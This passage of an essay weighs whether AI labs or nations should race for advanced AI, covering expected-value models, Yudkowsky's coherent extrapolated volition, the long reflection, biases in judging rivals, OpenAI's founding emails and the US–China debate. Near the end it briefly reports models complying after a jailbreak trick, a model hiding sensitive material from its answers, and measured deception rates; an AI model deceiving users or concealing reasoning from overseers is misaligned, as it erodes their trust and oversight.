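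A defender of racing can reply that a larger lead would give the winner more time to think. If racing reduced one's own chance of foolish lock-in to 40%, it would be worth 0.454 and would clearly be the better choice. This is possible, but a team that has neglected safety to get ahead will need much of its lead to make its AI safe, and it may also have promoted the people who worked fastest. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument for racing in this example therefore depends on whether racing raises or lowers the chance of foolish lock-in, which its supporters seldom discuss.

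Reducing the chance of foolish lock-in directly may be better than racing. If one's own side doesn't race, reducing its chance of foolish lock-in by ten percentage points adds 0.036 to the expected value. Reducing the rival's chance by ten points adds 0.038, nearly twenty times the gain from racing in the favourable case. The ratio is so high partly because racing only just breaks even in that case. A side that fears foolish lock-in by its rival therefore has a strong reason to help the rival think carefully.

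### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the first powerful AI should predict what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should then act where those predicted wishes agree, rather than carry out anyone's present wishes. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*.

The AI would start from a model of each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change with true information, years of thought and contact with other people. For each wish, it would track how unpredictable the wish is (*spread*), how far it contradicts itself (*muddle*), and how hard it would be to explain to the person today (*distance*). Then it would look for agreement, weighing the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear wish held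 by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people in the distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely or ask its programmers rather than guess.

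He soon decided that some of these rules might make the system too hard to change, but he published them along with his doubts. He meant the procedure only as a starting point. The AI would first work out what procedure people would want, and could then replace itself with a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would review the predicted outcome and could only accept or reject it.

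One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over the first AI. If every team would build an AI that consulted all of humanity equally, it would not matter which team finished first, and the values gap would be 0. Even if only one side adopted the plan, a rival that believed this would have less reason to fear losing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the rival would then take fewer risks.

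People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would probably fail at alignment and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He said this would be exactly as bad as a similar failure by well-meaning university researchers, who were far more likely to write one first.

He then imagined terrorists who were brilliant enough to succeed and humble enough to fear that their own mistake might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building such an AI. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't. They need advice that could save someone from errors he doesn't know he is making, and that they would be willing to take themselves. So they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and work out what he and everyone else in the world would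 think if they knew more. The terrorists could accept this because they expect that everyone who knew enough would see the truth of Islam, and an atheist could accept it while expecting the opposite.

This is a good argument for people who fear they might be wrong, but it wouldn't persuade someone like Dennis, another of Yudkowsky's characters, who thinks he ought to own the world. It also fails with real fanatics, who lack the doubts that the terrorists in the story have. Yudkowsky sets aside teams that are selfish or sure of themselves, and says he doesn't know whether the rest would have anything to fight over. His procedure might prevent a race between two cautious companies, but it offers much less protection against the rivals people fear most.

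It could also produce a terrible result while working as designed. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might turn out to care about kindness. The other 80% might let anyone do whatever they liked with their own computers, including creating conscious minds and torturing them, because the rule wouldn't hurt any of the voters. He thinks this could really happen, but refuses to prevent it by writing rights into the system, because the programmers would then be taking over the world. The programmers could still refuse to run the system, and he would allow them about three attempts to find a better procedure.

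LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the main problems with the proposal are that such a system would be hard to build and that human values may not converge. The AI is supposed to do nothing where people disagree, so a lack of convergence would not necessarily be a disaster. But the AI would then do little to prevent people from locking in something foolish by other means.

### The long reflection and viatopia

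People could also do the thinking themselves. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted the idea of a *long reflection*. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. They would first deal with the dangers that might force them to hurry. They would also put off irreversible choices until they understood them better, so they would lose little if they changed their minds after fifty years.

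Someone has to decide who takes part in a long reflection. Althaus and his co-authors think it natural to start by giving every living person equal representation. If there are moral truths, a wide range of views makes people more likely to find them, and if there are none, it may help people find principles that most can accept. But this would include fanatics, who want to lock in their present values and regard compromise as betrayal. One solution is to let everyone speak but limit the outcomes the process may choose, though someone would still have to set the limits. Althaus and his co-authors doubt that a literal long reflection is realistic, but they think careful deliberation should at least partly guide major decisions.

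MacAskill's more general idea is *viatopia*, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection is one form it might take. He compares aiming for viatopia to being lost and heading for higher ground, where travellers who don't know where to go can at least see more. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims for a particular ideal society, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He rejects utopianism because every generation's ideal society has looked dreadful to later ones. He thinks solving problems one at a time gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for example on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

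His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. These are useful for almost any aim. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and organising debate so that better arguments win over time.

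Rivals who disagree about the ideal society might still agree on much of this list. Even shallow agreement may be enough for viatopia, since its purpose is to let people postpone settling their disagreement about final aims. A fanatic would still object, because viatopia would keep open some futures that the fanatic considers sinful.

### What could go wrong with the safeguards

Choosing a procedure for reflection is itself a kind of lock-in. Yudkowsky admits that leaving decisions to humanity is still a decision, and that different starting procedures might lead to permanently different results. MacAskill's list includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements, which would also make mistakes in them hard to correct. One reader responded to Forethought that society should never give a final answer about how to live, even after eons. That would avoid a mistaken final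 answer, but it would also impose permanent openness on people who wanted to settle on a way of life. No choice is neutral, but some fix much less than others. For example, a procedure that lets people vote to abolish it leaves more room for correction than a fixed set of commandments.

Delay also has drawbacks. Around 60 million people die every year, and Grace notes that a later arrival of advanced AI would be fine for posterity but might deprive the present generation of the chance to live far longer. A 1,000-year delay would lose only one millionth of a billion-year future, while reducing one's own chance of foolish lock-in from 50% to 49% would make one's victory more than 1% better. People who care mainly about those now alive will give the delay more weight. But a winner could use its AI for medicine at once and put off only the decisions it could not reverse. Grace also thinks existing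 kinds of AI could do a lot for medicine and longevity even before anyone wins.

The most serious problem is that a winner may not keep its promise to reflect. A team might sincerely support a long reflection while it is behind, then decide after winning that its own judgement is good enough, and nobody could force it to wait. Yudkowsky remarks that refraining from taking over the world takes courage only when taking over seems like a good idea.

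The case for racing first and reflecting afterwards depends heavily on whether one's own side would keep its promise to reflect. Suppose its chance of foolish lock-in is only 10% if it keeps the promise. If it breaks the promise, the chance is 70% if it raced and 50% if it didn't. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is better only if the side is more than about 70% likely to keep its word. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have to make a similar estimate, with less reason to be generous.

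## How a team can judge its own values against a rival's

A promise to reflect after winning is useful only if the people who made it are still in charge then. "Our values" can mean those of a country's public, its leader, its institutions or the company that builds the AI. It can also mean the values of the AI itself, since even an obedient system has to fill gaps in its orders, and its training determines how it fills them. The person who argues for racing may control none of these.

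A team can easily compare the best of its own side with the worst of the other. Suppose a voter thinks that a future shaped by her fellow citizens would be worth 1 and a future shaped by the rival's ruler would be worth 0.5. But if her side wins, a small group has an even chance of taking control of the AI, and she would value that future at only 0.6. Her side's victory is then worth 0.8 on average, and the values gap falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, which is below the break-even gap of 0.48 in the first worked example. The rival's side is mixed too, and its engineers or its public may be kinder than its ruler.

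Grace discusses people who worry about safety but take jobs advancing AI to influence what happens. She suspects that people commonly overrate "having a person with my values doing X". If a superhuman AI will pursue whatever goals it happens to have, she argues, the feelings of the person who switches it on matter very little, though she would still give a lot to be in the room. Her argument is weaker if alignment works, because the operator's intentions then affect the outcome. Even then, a well-meaning operator answers to a boss, who answers to investors or a government.

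She also complains that people say "we" without asking whom they are speaking for. They usually mean the United States, the AI safety community, or themselves and their readers, and these are not always the people they can most easily influence.

### Why each side prefers itself

Each team judges both sets of values by the values it already has, so it will nearly always prefer its own. That preference is therefore very weak evidence that its values are better. Suppose a team has a 95% chance of preferring its own values if they are better and a 90% chance if they are worse. A team that starts at even odds and then notices this preference should raise its confidence that its values are better to only about 51%.

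Someone who thinks there is no fact about which values are better can still misjudge how her side compares with a rival. Suppose she wants a future full of music and her rival wants one full of prayer. Hers is better by the only standard she accepts, but she can be wrong about what the rival wants, how much she would mind it after more thought, and whether her own side would provide the music. She can look for evidence on all three.

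### Three less circular tests

One test is how each side has treated foreigners, minorities and prisoners who could not fight back, because whoever wins will have power over billions of people who had no part in the victory. This test can mislead if one side has had more opportunities to do harm, since a country that has never had an empire may have been too weak to build one rather than too kind. The team also has to decide who counts as an outsider, because every rich country does badly if farm animals are included.

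Another test is whether a side lets other people correct its values. A team can check whether critics publish freely, whether anyone can remove the leaders, and whether the side has ever admitted a serious moral mistake and changed its laws. This is good evidence about whether a side would foolishly lock in its values. But a side can also revise its values for the worse, and one that tolerates critics because it needs their work may stop tolerating them when AI can do that work. The test also isn't neutral, because someone who believes that God has already revealed the right values will see no merit in being ready to change them.

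A person can also ask which side she would want to win if she didn't know which side she was on. In the made-up example below, side A has 10% of the world's people and side B has 20%. The numbers show how good life would be for each group, with disaster at 0.

| | A's people (10%) | B's people (20%) | Everyone else (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6.9 |
| B wins | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 |

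A member of A who thinks only of her own people favors A by 0.6, while a member of B who does the same favors B by 0.5. Someone who doesn't know which person they will be still favors A, but only by about 0.04. Most people belong to neither side, so the answer depends mainly on how each winner would treat third countries.

This removes a person's favouritism towards her own group, but she still fills in the table using her own beliefs. If she thinks life without free speech is barely worth living, she will give B's victory low numbers wherever she imagines being born. The table also leaves out everyone who doesn't exist yet, and they would make up nearly all of the long-run future.

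### Biases in the comparison

Psychologists have measured several biases that could make a rival's values look worse than they are. None of their experiments was about AI, and most compared individuals or political parties.

In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) asked 270 adults to judge themselves and the average person. Jacobs, in *We Are Absurdly Confident of Our Superiority*, reports that the participants were recruited online and judged 30 traits. The traits covered morality, sociability and agency (roughly, competence and drive). Rating oneself above average can be accurate. Someone who knows that her IQ is 140 and that the average is 100 is right to think she is unusual (British Psychological Society, 2016). Tappin and McKay therefore tried to measure only the irrational part of each person's self-praise.

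One study found that virtually everyone irrationally inflated their own moral qualities, more than they inflated other kinds of trait. The inflation was not associated with self-esteem. Even prisoners rate themselves as more moral than law-abiding citizens, as Young (2017) notes in *Belief in our moral superiority is the most irrational self-enhancing bias*. These results concern how people see themselves, and a person could overrate her own honesty but judge her country's accurately. When the study came out, the researchers were still investigating whether groups have the same illusion, according to Medical Xpress' *Who is the fairest of them all?* (2016).

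Asking which values people would hold after more thought may not free a team from its bias, because people tend to expect that others will come to agree with them. For *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Rogers, Moore and Norton asked 254 Americans for their own views on nine topics and for their predictions of what other people would think later. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% expected more Americans to share their view in 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to get.

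In another of their studies, with 602 participants, supporters of Donald Trump thought 49% of the people taking the survey supported him and expected 57% to do so a year later. His opponents thought 37% supported him and expected 29% to do so a year later. The same pattern appeared when participants could earn money for accurate predictions. Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 824 people in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and 62% expected their country's citizens to come to share their political leaning, compared with about a third by chance. The effect was stronger in China and Japan, and the Dutch result on its own was not statistically significant.

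The belief was also stronger when people saw their opinion as objective. In an experiment with 277 people, some wrote about why a sensible person would choose the phone system they themselves preferred, and others wrote about why a sensible person might choose the other one. In the first group, 85% expected their preferred system to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% in the second. Opinions about phones and presidents differ greatly from ideals for the distant future, but people probably have even less to check their predictions against when they imagine what humanity would want after a thousand years of reflection. Two rivals could therefore each sincerely say that reflection would prove them right.

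A team that expects its rival to eventually come to share its values has a weaker case for racing, because it only has to worry that the rival will foolishly lock in its current values before then.

People also misjudge why their opponents fight. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people on both sides of two conflicts how much love of their own group and hatred of the other motivated each side. The table gives average ratings, which are comparable only within a row. Each American rated only one party, while the Israelis and Palestinians rated both sides.

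| Participants | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought their own side acted more from love and the other side more from hate, though the Palestinians rated their own side's two motives almost equally. Among another 498 Israelis, those who saw more hate and less love in Palestinian motives were somewhat less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23).

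Waytz and colleagues call this pattern a bias, but they mean a tendency in people's answers, which need not be an error because one side in a conflict may really be more hateful. Their last experiment suggests that people can do better. Among 331 Americans, those offered no incentive rated the other party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. Those offered money for an accurate answer reversed the pattern, rating it 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love. Most people don't consider how the other party would describe itself unless they are paid to, so the incentive helped even if it only led them to guess at that description.

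Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same large effect in two new samples of 635 and 641 Democrats and Republicans, and again when 500 of the second group returned three months later. They say nobody had replicated the effect before. They did not preregister their studies. They also tested only American parties, so the results for Israelis and Palestinians still need an independent check.

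They also found that people who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but did not think better of their own party's. Perceived threat accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings of the other party in the first sample and 9% in the second. It is unclear which causes which, since people may feel threatened because they think their opponents are hateful. But if threat does distort judgement, a team will judge its rival least reliably when the race is close, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners on safety.

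### Correcting the estimate

A team that knows its judgement is unreliable can shrink its estimate of the gap. Suppose it judges the gap to be 0.5. Before considering this particular rival, it had no reason to think that either side's values were better, so its prior estimate was zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2. A negative gap would mean that the rival's values were the better ones. The team's judgements of such gaps are typically wrong by about 0.3. If both spreads follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is:

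corrected gap = judged gap × prior spread² / (prior spread² + error²)

This gives 0.5 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.15. A judgement that narrowly favoured racing in the first worked example now counts clearly against it.

The formula assumes that a team is as likely to underestimate the gap as to overestimate it, but the psychology suggests that teams usually overestimate it. If the team inflates the gap by 0.1 on average, it should subtract that before shrinking the rest, which leaves about 0.12. There is also a selection effect. If ten teams judge their rivals independently, the ones that most overestimate the gap will be the most eager to race, so an unusually eager team should suspect that its estimate is too high.

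The obvious reply is that some differences between regimes are enormous and well documented. Some governments have murdered or starved millions of their own people, and others haven't. An American in 1942 who had shrunk the estimated gap between an Allied and a Nazi victory to 0.15 would have made a terrible mistake. On this view, the prior spread should be much wider than 0.2, and good records should also reduce the error. The table shows how much these two changes matter when the judged gap is 0.5.

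| Prior spread | Typical error | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The reply is sound for some pairs of rivals. If the judged gap is 0.8, the prior spread is 0.6 and the error is 0.3, the corrected gap is 0.64, which is more than enough to justify racing in the worked example. But a narrow prior makes more sense for two AI companies in the same city that hire from the same universities.

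However, a team would be counting the same evidence twice if it arrived at 0.5 by reading about the rival's crimes and then used those crimes to widen the prior. It can use the general fact that regimes have often differed a great deal. The records also describe what regimes did over years or decades, while the values gap concerns the whole future, including what the winner would later want. Even with good evidence about a government's prisons, a forecast of what its successors would do with other star systems may be far off.

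The first row of the table represents a hasty judgement. Grace makes a similar point about plans that are good only if one's own detailed reasoning is right, and she includes arms races between superpowers among them. The less thought people have given such a plan, she argues, the more they should favor actions that are good under most assumptions. Someone who has only just thought of taking out a large loan for a fancy car probably shouldn't do it, but after a month's thought she might have reason to believe that hers is the rare case where it is a good idea.

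### The founders of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders made this kind of comparison in their private emails. They started the company partly in response to Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. The emails became public because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good to him for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and said the project would support regulation. The message contains the first and third premises of the racing argument, but no reason to think that Google's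 values were worse.

A month later Altman proposed that the new organisation should use AI for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although the plan was meant to distribute power, five wealthy men from the American technology industry would decide what was good for the world when that wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

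When OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015, DeepMind was expected to make counter-offers to its staff. That day Altman told Musk that the staff felt great and were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the team that other organisations outgunned them but "we have right on our side". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This resembles the pattern that Waytz and colleagues found, in which people see their own side as acting from love and the other side as acting from a worse motive. The resemblance doesn't prove that Musk was wrong about DeepMind, but the collected emails contain no evidence for his description of its philosophy.

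In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted challenged the founders' confidence, warning Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that it would make sense to be less open as the technology came closer, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it. Musk replied "Yup", but OpenAI still emphasised sharing in public.

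By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars and would have to set up a for-profit company. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and proposed a path that ended in a government project.

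They then had to decide who would control the company. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk demanded majority ownership and the chief executive post. In an email that September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board.

On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they had been wrong to come close to accepting his terms. They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they told him the negotiation had shown them that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They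 also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motive. They admitted that hopes of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over.

In 28 months, OpenAI's founders had gone from worrying about Google's motives to worrying about each other's. Brockman and Sutskever asked what the proposed structure would allow its leader to do, applying to their own side the standard they had been applying to DeepMind. This was a better question than the one in Altman's first email, because what a structure allows is easier to check than whether someone's values are good, and the answer doesn't depend on which side the judge belongs to.

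Even so, the founders still saw their moral standing as an advantage. In January 2018 Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. He wrote that to keep it they should try to remain a non-profit, work harder on safety and refuse to risk the world in a close race, since it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. Musk left the board the next month. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit, with a cap on investors' returns. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

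The lawsuit has continued to produce documents. OpenAI published emails in March 2024, which Fortune (2024) reported as showing that Musk had backed its fundraising, and published more that December. The 2026 trial brought further emails and corporate papers, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In one exhibit, an email to OpenAI's board dated 1 October 2022 and quoted by Willison (2026), Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a competitor, or anyone else did. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Such a release would have put AI in more people's hands, as the founders had said they wanted, but it was also meant to keep competitors out.

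Both sides in a lawsuit choose documents that help them, and emails leave out what people said in person. Readers of *OpenAI Email Archives* on the forum LessWrong disagree about how carefully the founders thought. One infers from the lack of any record that nobody at such companies discusses these questions rationally. Another calls this overstated, because Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015, and Altman had published reflective posts about AGI that year. The second reader is right that the lack of a record proves little. But someone can study the dangers of AI for years without asking whether a rival would handle them worse.

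## The United States and China as the test case

In their dispute with Musk, Brockman and Sutskever asked what OpenAI's proposed structure would allow its leader to do. The best-known advocates of an American lead over China ask the same question about governments, and they rely on the answer more than on any claim that Americans have better values.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition won the ground war in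 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the side that is behind, because better sensors could find its submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

The coalition did not take over Iraq, though, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The war shows that a side with a technological lead can destroy an enemy's army, but the racing argument only works if the lead also gives that side lasting control.

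Aschenbrenner's main fear is a dictator whose robot soldiers and police always obey him, so that he never has to worry about a coup or an uprising. The Chinese Communist Party has recently put a million Uyghurs in camps and crushed dissent in Hong Kong, and Aschenbrenner worries that AI could make its rule permanent, though he admits he doesn't know what the party intends. He says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts institutions that let people experiment and correct their mistakes. This partly answers the objection that each side judges by its own values, because he only has to show that Americans have a better chance of changing their values if those values are wrong.

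Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about how much good AI could do, but *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes how autocrats could misuse it. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse to do terrible things. AI could replace them. It could fly armed drones, read everyone's messages to find secret dissenters, wear down their opposition with personalized propaganda, and advise the ruler on strategy. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to have the most powerful AI so that the coalition can defend itself and limit what autocracies do with theirs. Tegmark calls this strategy the "entente" in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and thinks it would harm American security, whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

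Amodei ranks the CCP as the most serious threat because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second and also lists AI companies like his own.

These arguments contain four separate reasons to prefer an American victory:

- The Chinese government already represses its people, and AI would let it do so more thoroughly.
- American courts, legislators and journalists can restrain a leader who misuses AI.
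- Elections let Americans replace their leaders and change their country's values.
- Americans discuss the dangers of AI openly, so they are more likely to notice and prevent a disaster.

Open discussion mostly affects how carelessly AI is built. If it makes American AI safer, a smaller gap in values would be enough to justify racing, but the actual gap between the two countries doesn't grow as a result.

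Repression inside China is a reason to want an American lead only if the lead would change what happens there. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once an American win is certain, including a guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs. Under that deal, the Communist Party could keep using AI against its own citizens. Amodei himself points out that several powers could each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. Chinese citizens would benefit only if foreigners used the lead to restrain or overthrow their government.

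One critic of the race separates three fears: that China might take over other countries, that it might become so rich and admired that they copy its system, and that its government might become too strong for anyone to overthrow. Evidence about surveillance in Xinjiang is most relevant to the third, but advocates of a US lead often present it as evidence that China would conquer the world.

### A question from outside both countries

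In April 2025, a LessWrong forum user who was a citizen of neither country asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government). The user granted, for the sake of argument, that the AI would serve the national interest of the power that built it. The user did not find it obvious whether a foreigner would live better under an AI loyal to the American constitution or one loyal to "Marxism with Chinese characteristics", and thought China had the more intelligent governing class.

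The best replies in favour of the United States were about institutions. One reader expected the world to hear less about warning signs from a Chinese AI project than from an American one, because the CCP had suppressed information about the origins of Covid. Another argued that Americans would get several chances to change direction before anyone locked in the long-run future. For example, if AI put most people out of work, American voters might quickly demand a generous basic income, while China might keep its existing system.

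Other readers doubted that Americans would share the benefits. One expected the CCP to distribute wealth more fairly, because the gains from American productivity had gone mostly to the very rich. Another replied that Xi Jinping, China's leader, opposes "welfarism" and tells young people to endure hardship. Neither had much evidence about how a government would behave if wealth were almost free. The reader who quoted Xi admitted that a government's attitude to welfare may change when welfare no longer strains its budget.

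A subtler reply was that Americans tend to think democracy is good for all people, so an American AI might impose it on other countries. A Chinese AI might promote Confucian ideas only in China and let foreigners keep their own, as long as they did China no harm. Someone who likes American values could therefore still fear an American victory more, because it might make worldwide rule by one power more likely. Another reader disagreed, because the United States had mostly left other countries alone even when it had extreme military dominance.

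In June 2026, a writer from a country allied with the United States returned to the question on the same forum. The writer had assumed that China must not win, but changed their mind after hearing Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, on a podcast. The argument is that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power and a superintelligent AI that nobody controls would threaten its rule, so the party has a strong motive to detect and stop one. On this view, the more someone thinks the party cares about power, the more they can trust it to guard against that danger.

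The writer also gave evidence that China will accept slower progress for other aims. China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States allowed their export, apparently to protect its own chip industry. Its government publicised court rulings that protect workers replaced by AI. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with $56 billion in Chinese government funding, the highest estimate the writer could find, the Chinese total is only about a quarter of the American private figure.

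These choices show that China's government has other priorities, but they don't show that it fears losing control of AI. A country that wants independence from foreign suppliers would refuse the chips too. The party may also be unable to act on such a fear. The writer worries that officials would hide problems, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and that a concerned engineer would have to tell superiors privately instead of warning the public. One reader also pointed out that a party afraid of rebellion would want an AI it could control, because such an AI could enforce loyalty better than people can.

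Shih's point can therefore make a disaster from Chinese AI look less likely while making a Chinese success look worse. In the earlier example, a careless rival's AI had a 30% chance of causing disaster, and racing was worthwhile if the values gap exceeded 0.21. If fear for its own power made the rival careful enough to cut that chance to 5%, racing would require a gap of about 0.42. Someone who accepts Shih's point has to raise the break-even gap and then ask whether the actual values gap has risen by as much.

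### Checking the reasons

The evidence of Chinese repression is strong. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), security agencies in Xinjiang use facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications on a scale that human police could not manage alone. Comparisons with the United States depend on what one counts. One critic of the race noted that China's imprisonment rate is about a fifth of the American rate. Others replied that this leaves out censorship, limits on moving to cities and the one-child policy, and the critic later agreed that the figure was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

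China's record abroad looks more peaceful than that of the United States, but it is weak evidence of what China would do with overwhelming power. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. China spends about 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share. Since 1949, though, it has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, and it claims Taiwan. It also has little ability to send forces across an ocean, so it has had less opportunity to fight distant wars. The United States might have looked just as harmless to Europeans in 1895, before it became a world power.

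The United States has had much more power to use than China, so its record is more informative, and some of it is bad. Current Affairs, an American magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while giving AI to a government that has just invaded one country and is trying to starve another into submission. This is a serious objection to trusting a particular president, but a weaker one to trusting the country's ability to replace him, which Aschenbrenner is counting on. In a Gallup poll cited in the June 2026 post, more people worldwide disapproved of each country than approved of it.

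Ordinary people may differ less in their values than their governments do. One reader of the 2025 post cites a study by Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey to compare support for personal freedom, gender equality and democracy in 87 countries. Japan scored higher than the United States and the United Kingdom, and the difference between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel controlled for education, scientific output and access to information. The study is good evidence against the idea that Asians have permanently different values, but poor evidence about what a Chinese victory would bring, because the CCP restricts access to information and controlling for that access removes part of the effect of its rule.

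The United States seems to have a clearer advantage in openness about AI risk. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A US government centre found that one version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often release their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards.

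Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on their chips, so it has reasons to choose unflattering figures. A test by the technology company Cisco found a much smaller difference. An earlier version of R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, but Meta's Llama 3.1 also failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%. All three did equally badly on chemical and biological prompts. Both tests measured whether a model helps criminals, which does not show whether it would try to escape its owners' control.

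China has a debate about AI safety. Concordia AI reported in 2024 that the Chinese discussion sometimes extends to human extinction, though it is far less prominent than in the United States. American openness has not always led to restraint. In 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate.

Current models offer some evidence about the values an AI might bring to its work. Researchers who audited DeepSeek found that politically sensitive material often appeared in its private reasoning but not in its answers. Its developers had trained it to withhold the material but had not removed the underlying knowledge. Some people fear that this kind of training makes Chinese models better at lying, but the June 2026 post found no evidence of it. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5%,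 while the only two American models tested had rates of 47% and 59%. Readers also observed that Chinese models learn from a great deal of Western text and often express Western-sounding attitudes. This evidence reveals little about a future system whose owner could choose its values more deliberately.

China's aims may also differ from what the racing argument assumes. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the essay behind the 2025 podcast episode mentioned earlier, Alexander describes a Chinese strategy that observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to match American chips. Until then it would accept AI that is one or two years behind, and try to do better at putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Alexander infers that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since otherwise such a delay would terrify them. Anthropic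 says the party is determined to make China the leading AI power, and cites a national initiative to spread AI through the economy and army plans for AI-enabled war. These plans are compatible with fast follow, because a government can want to lead in economic and military uses of AI without trying to determine the long-run future.

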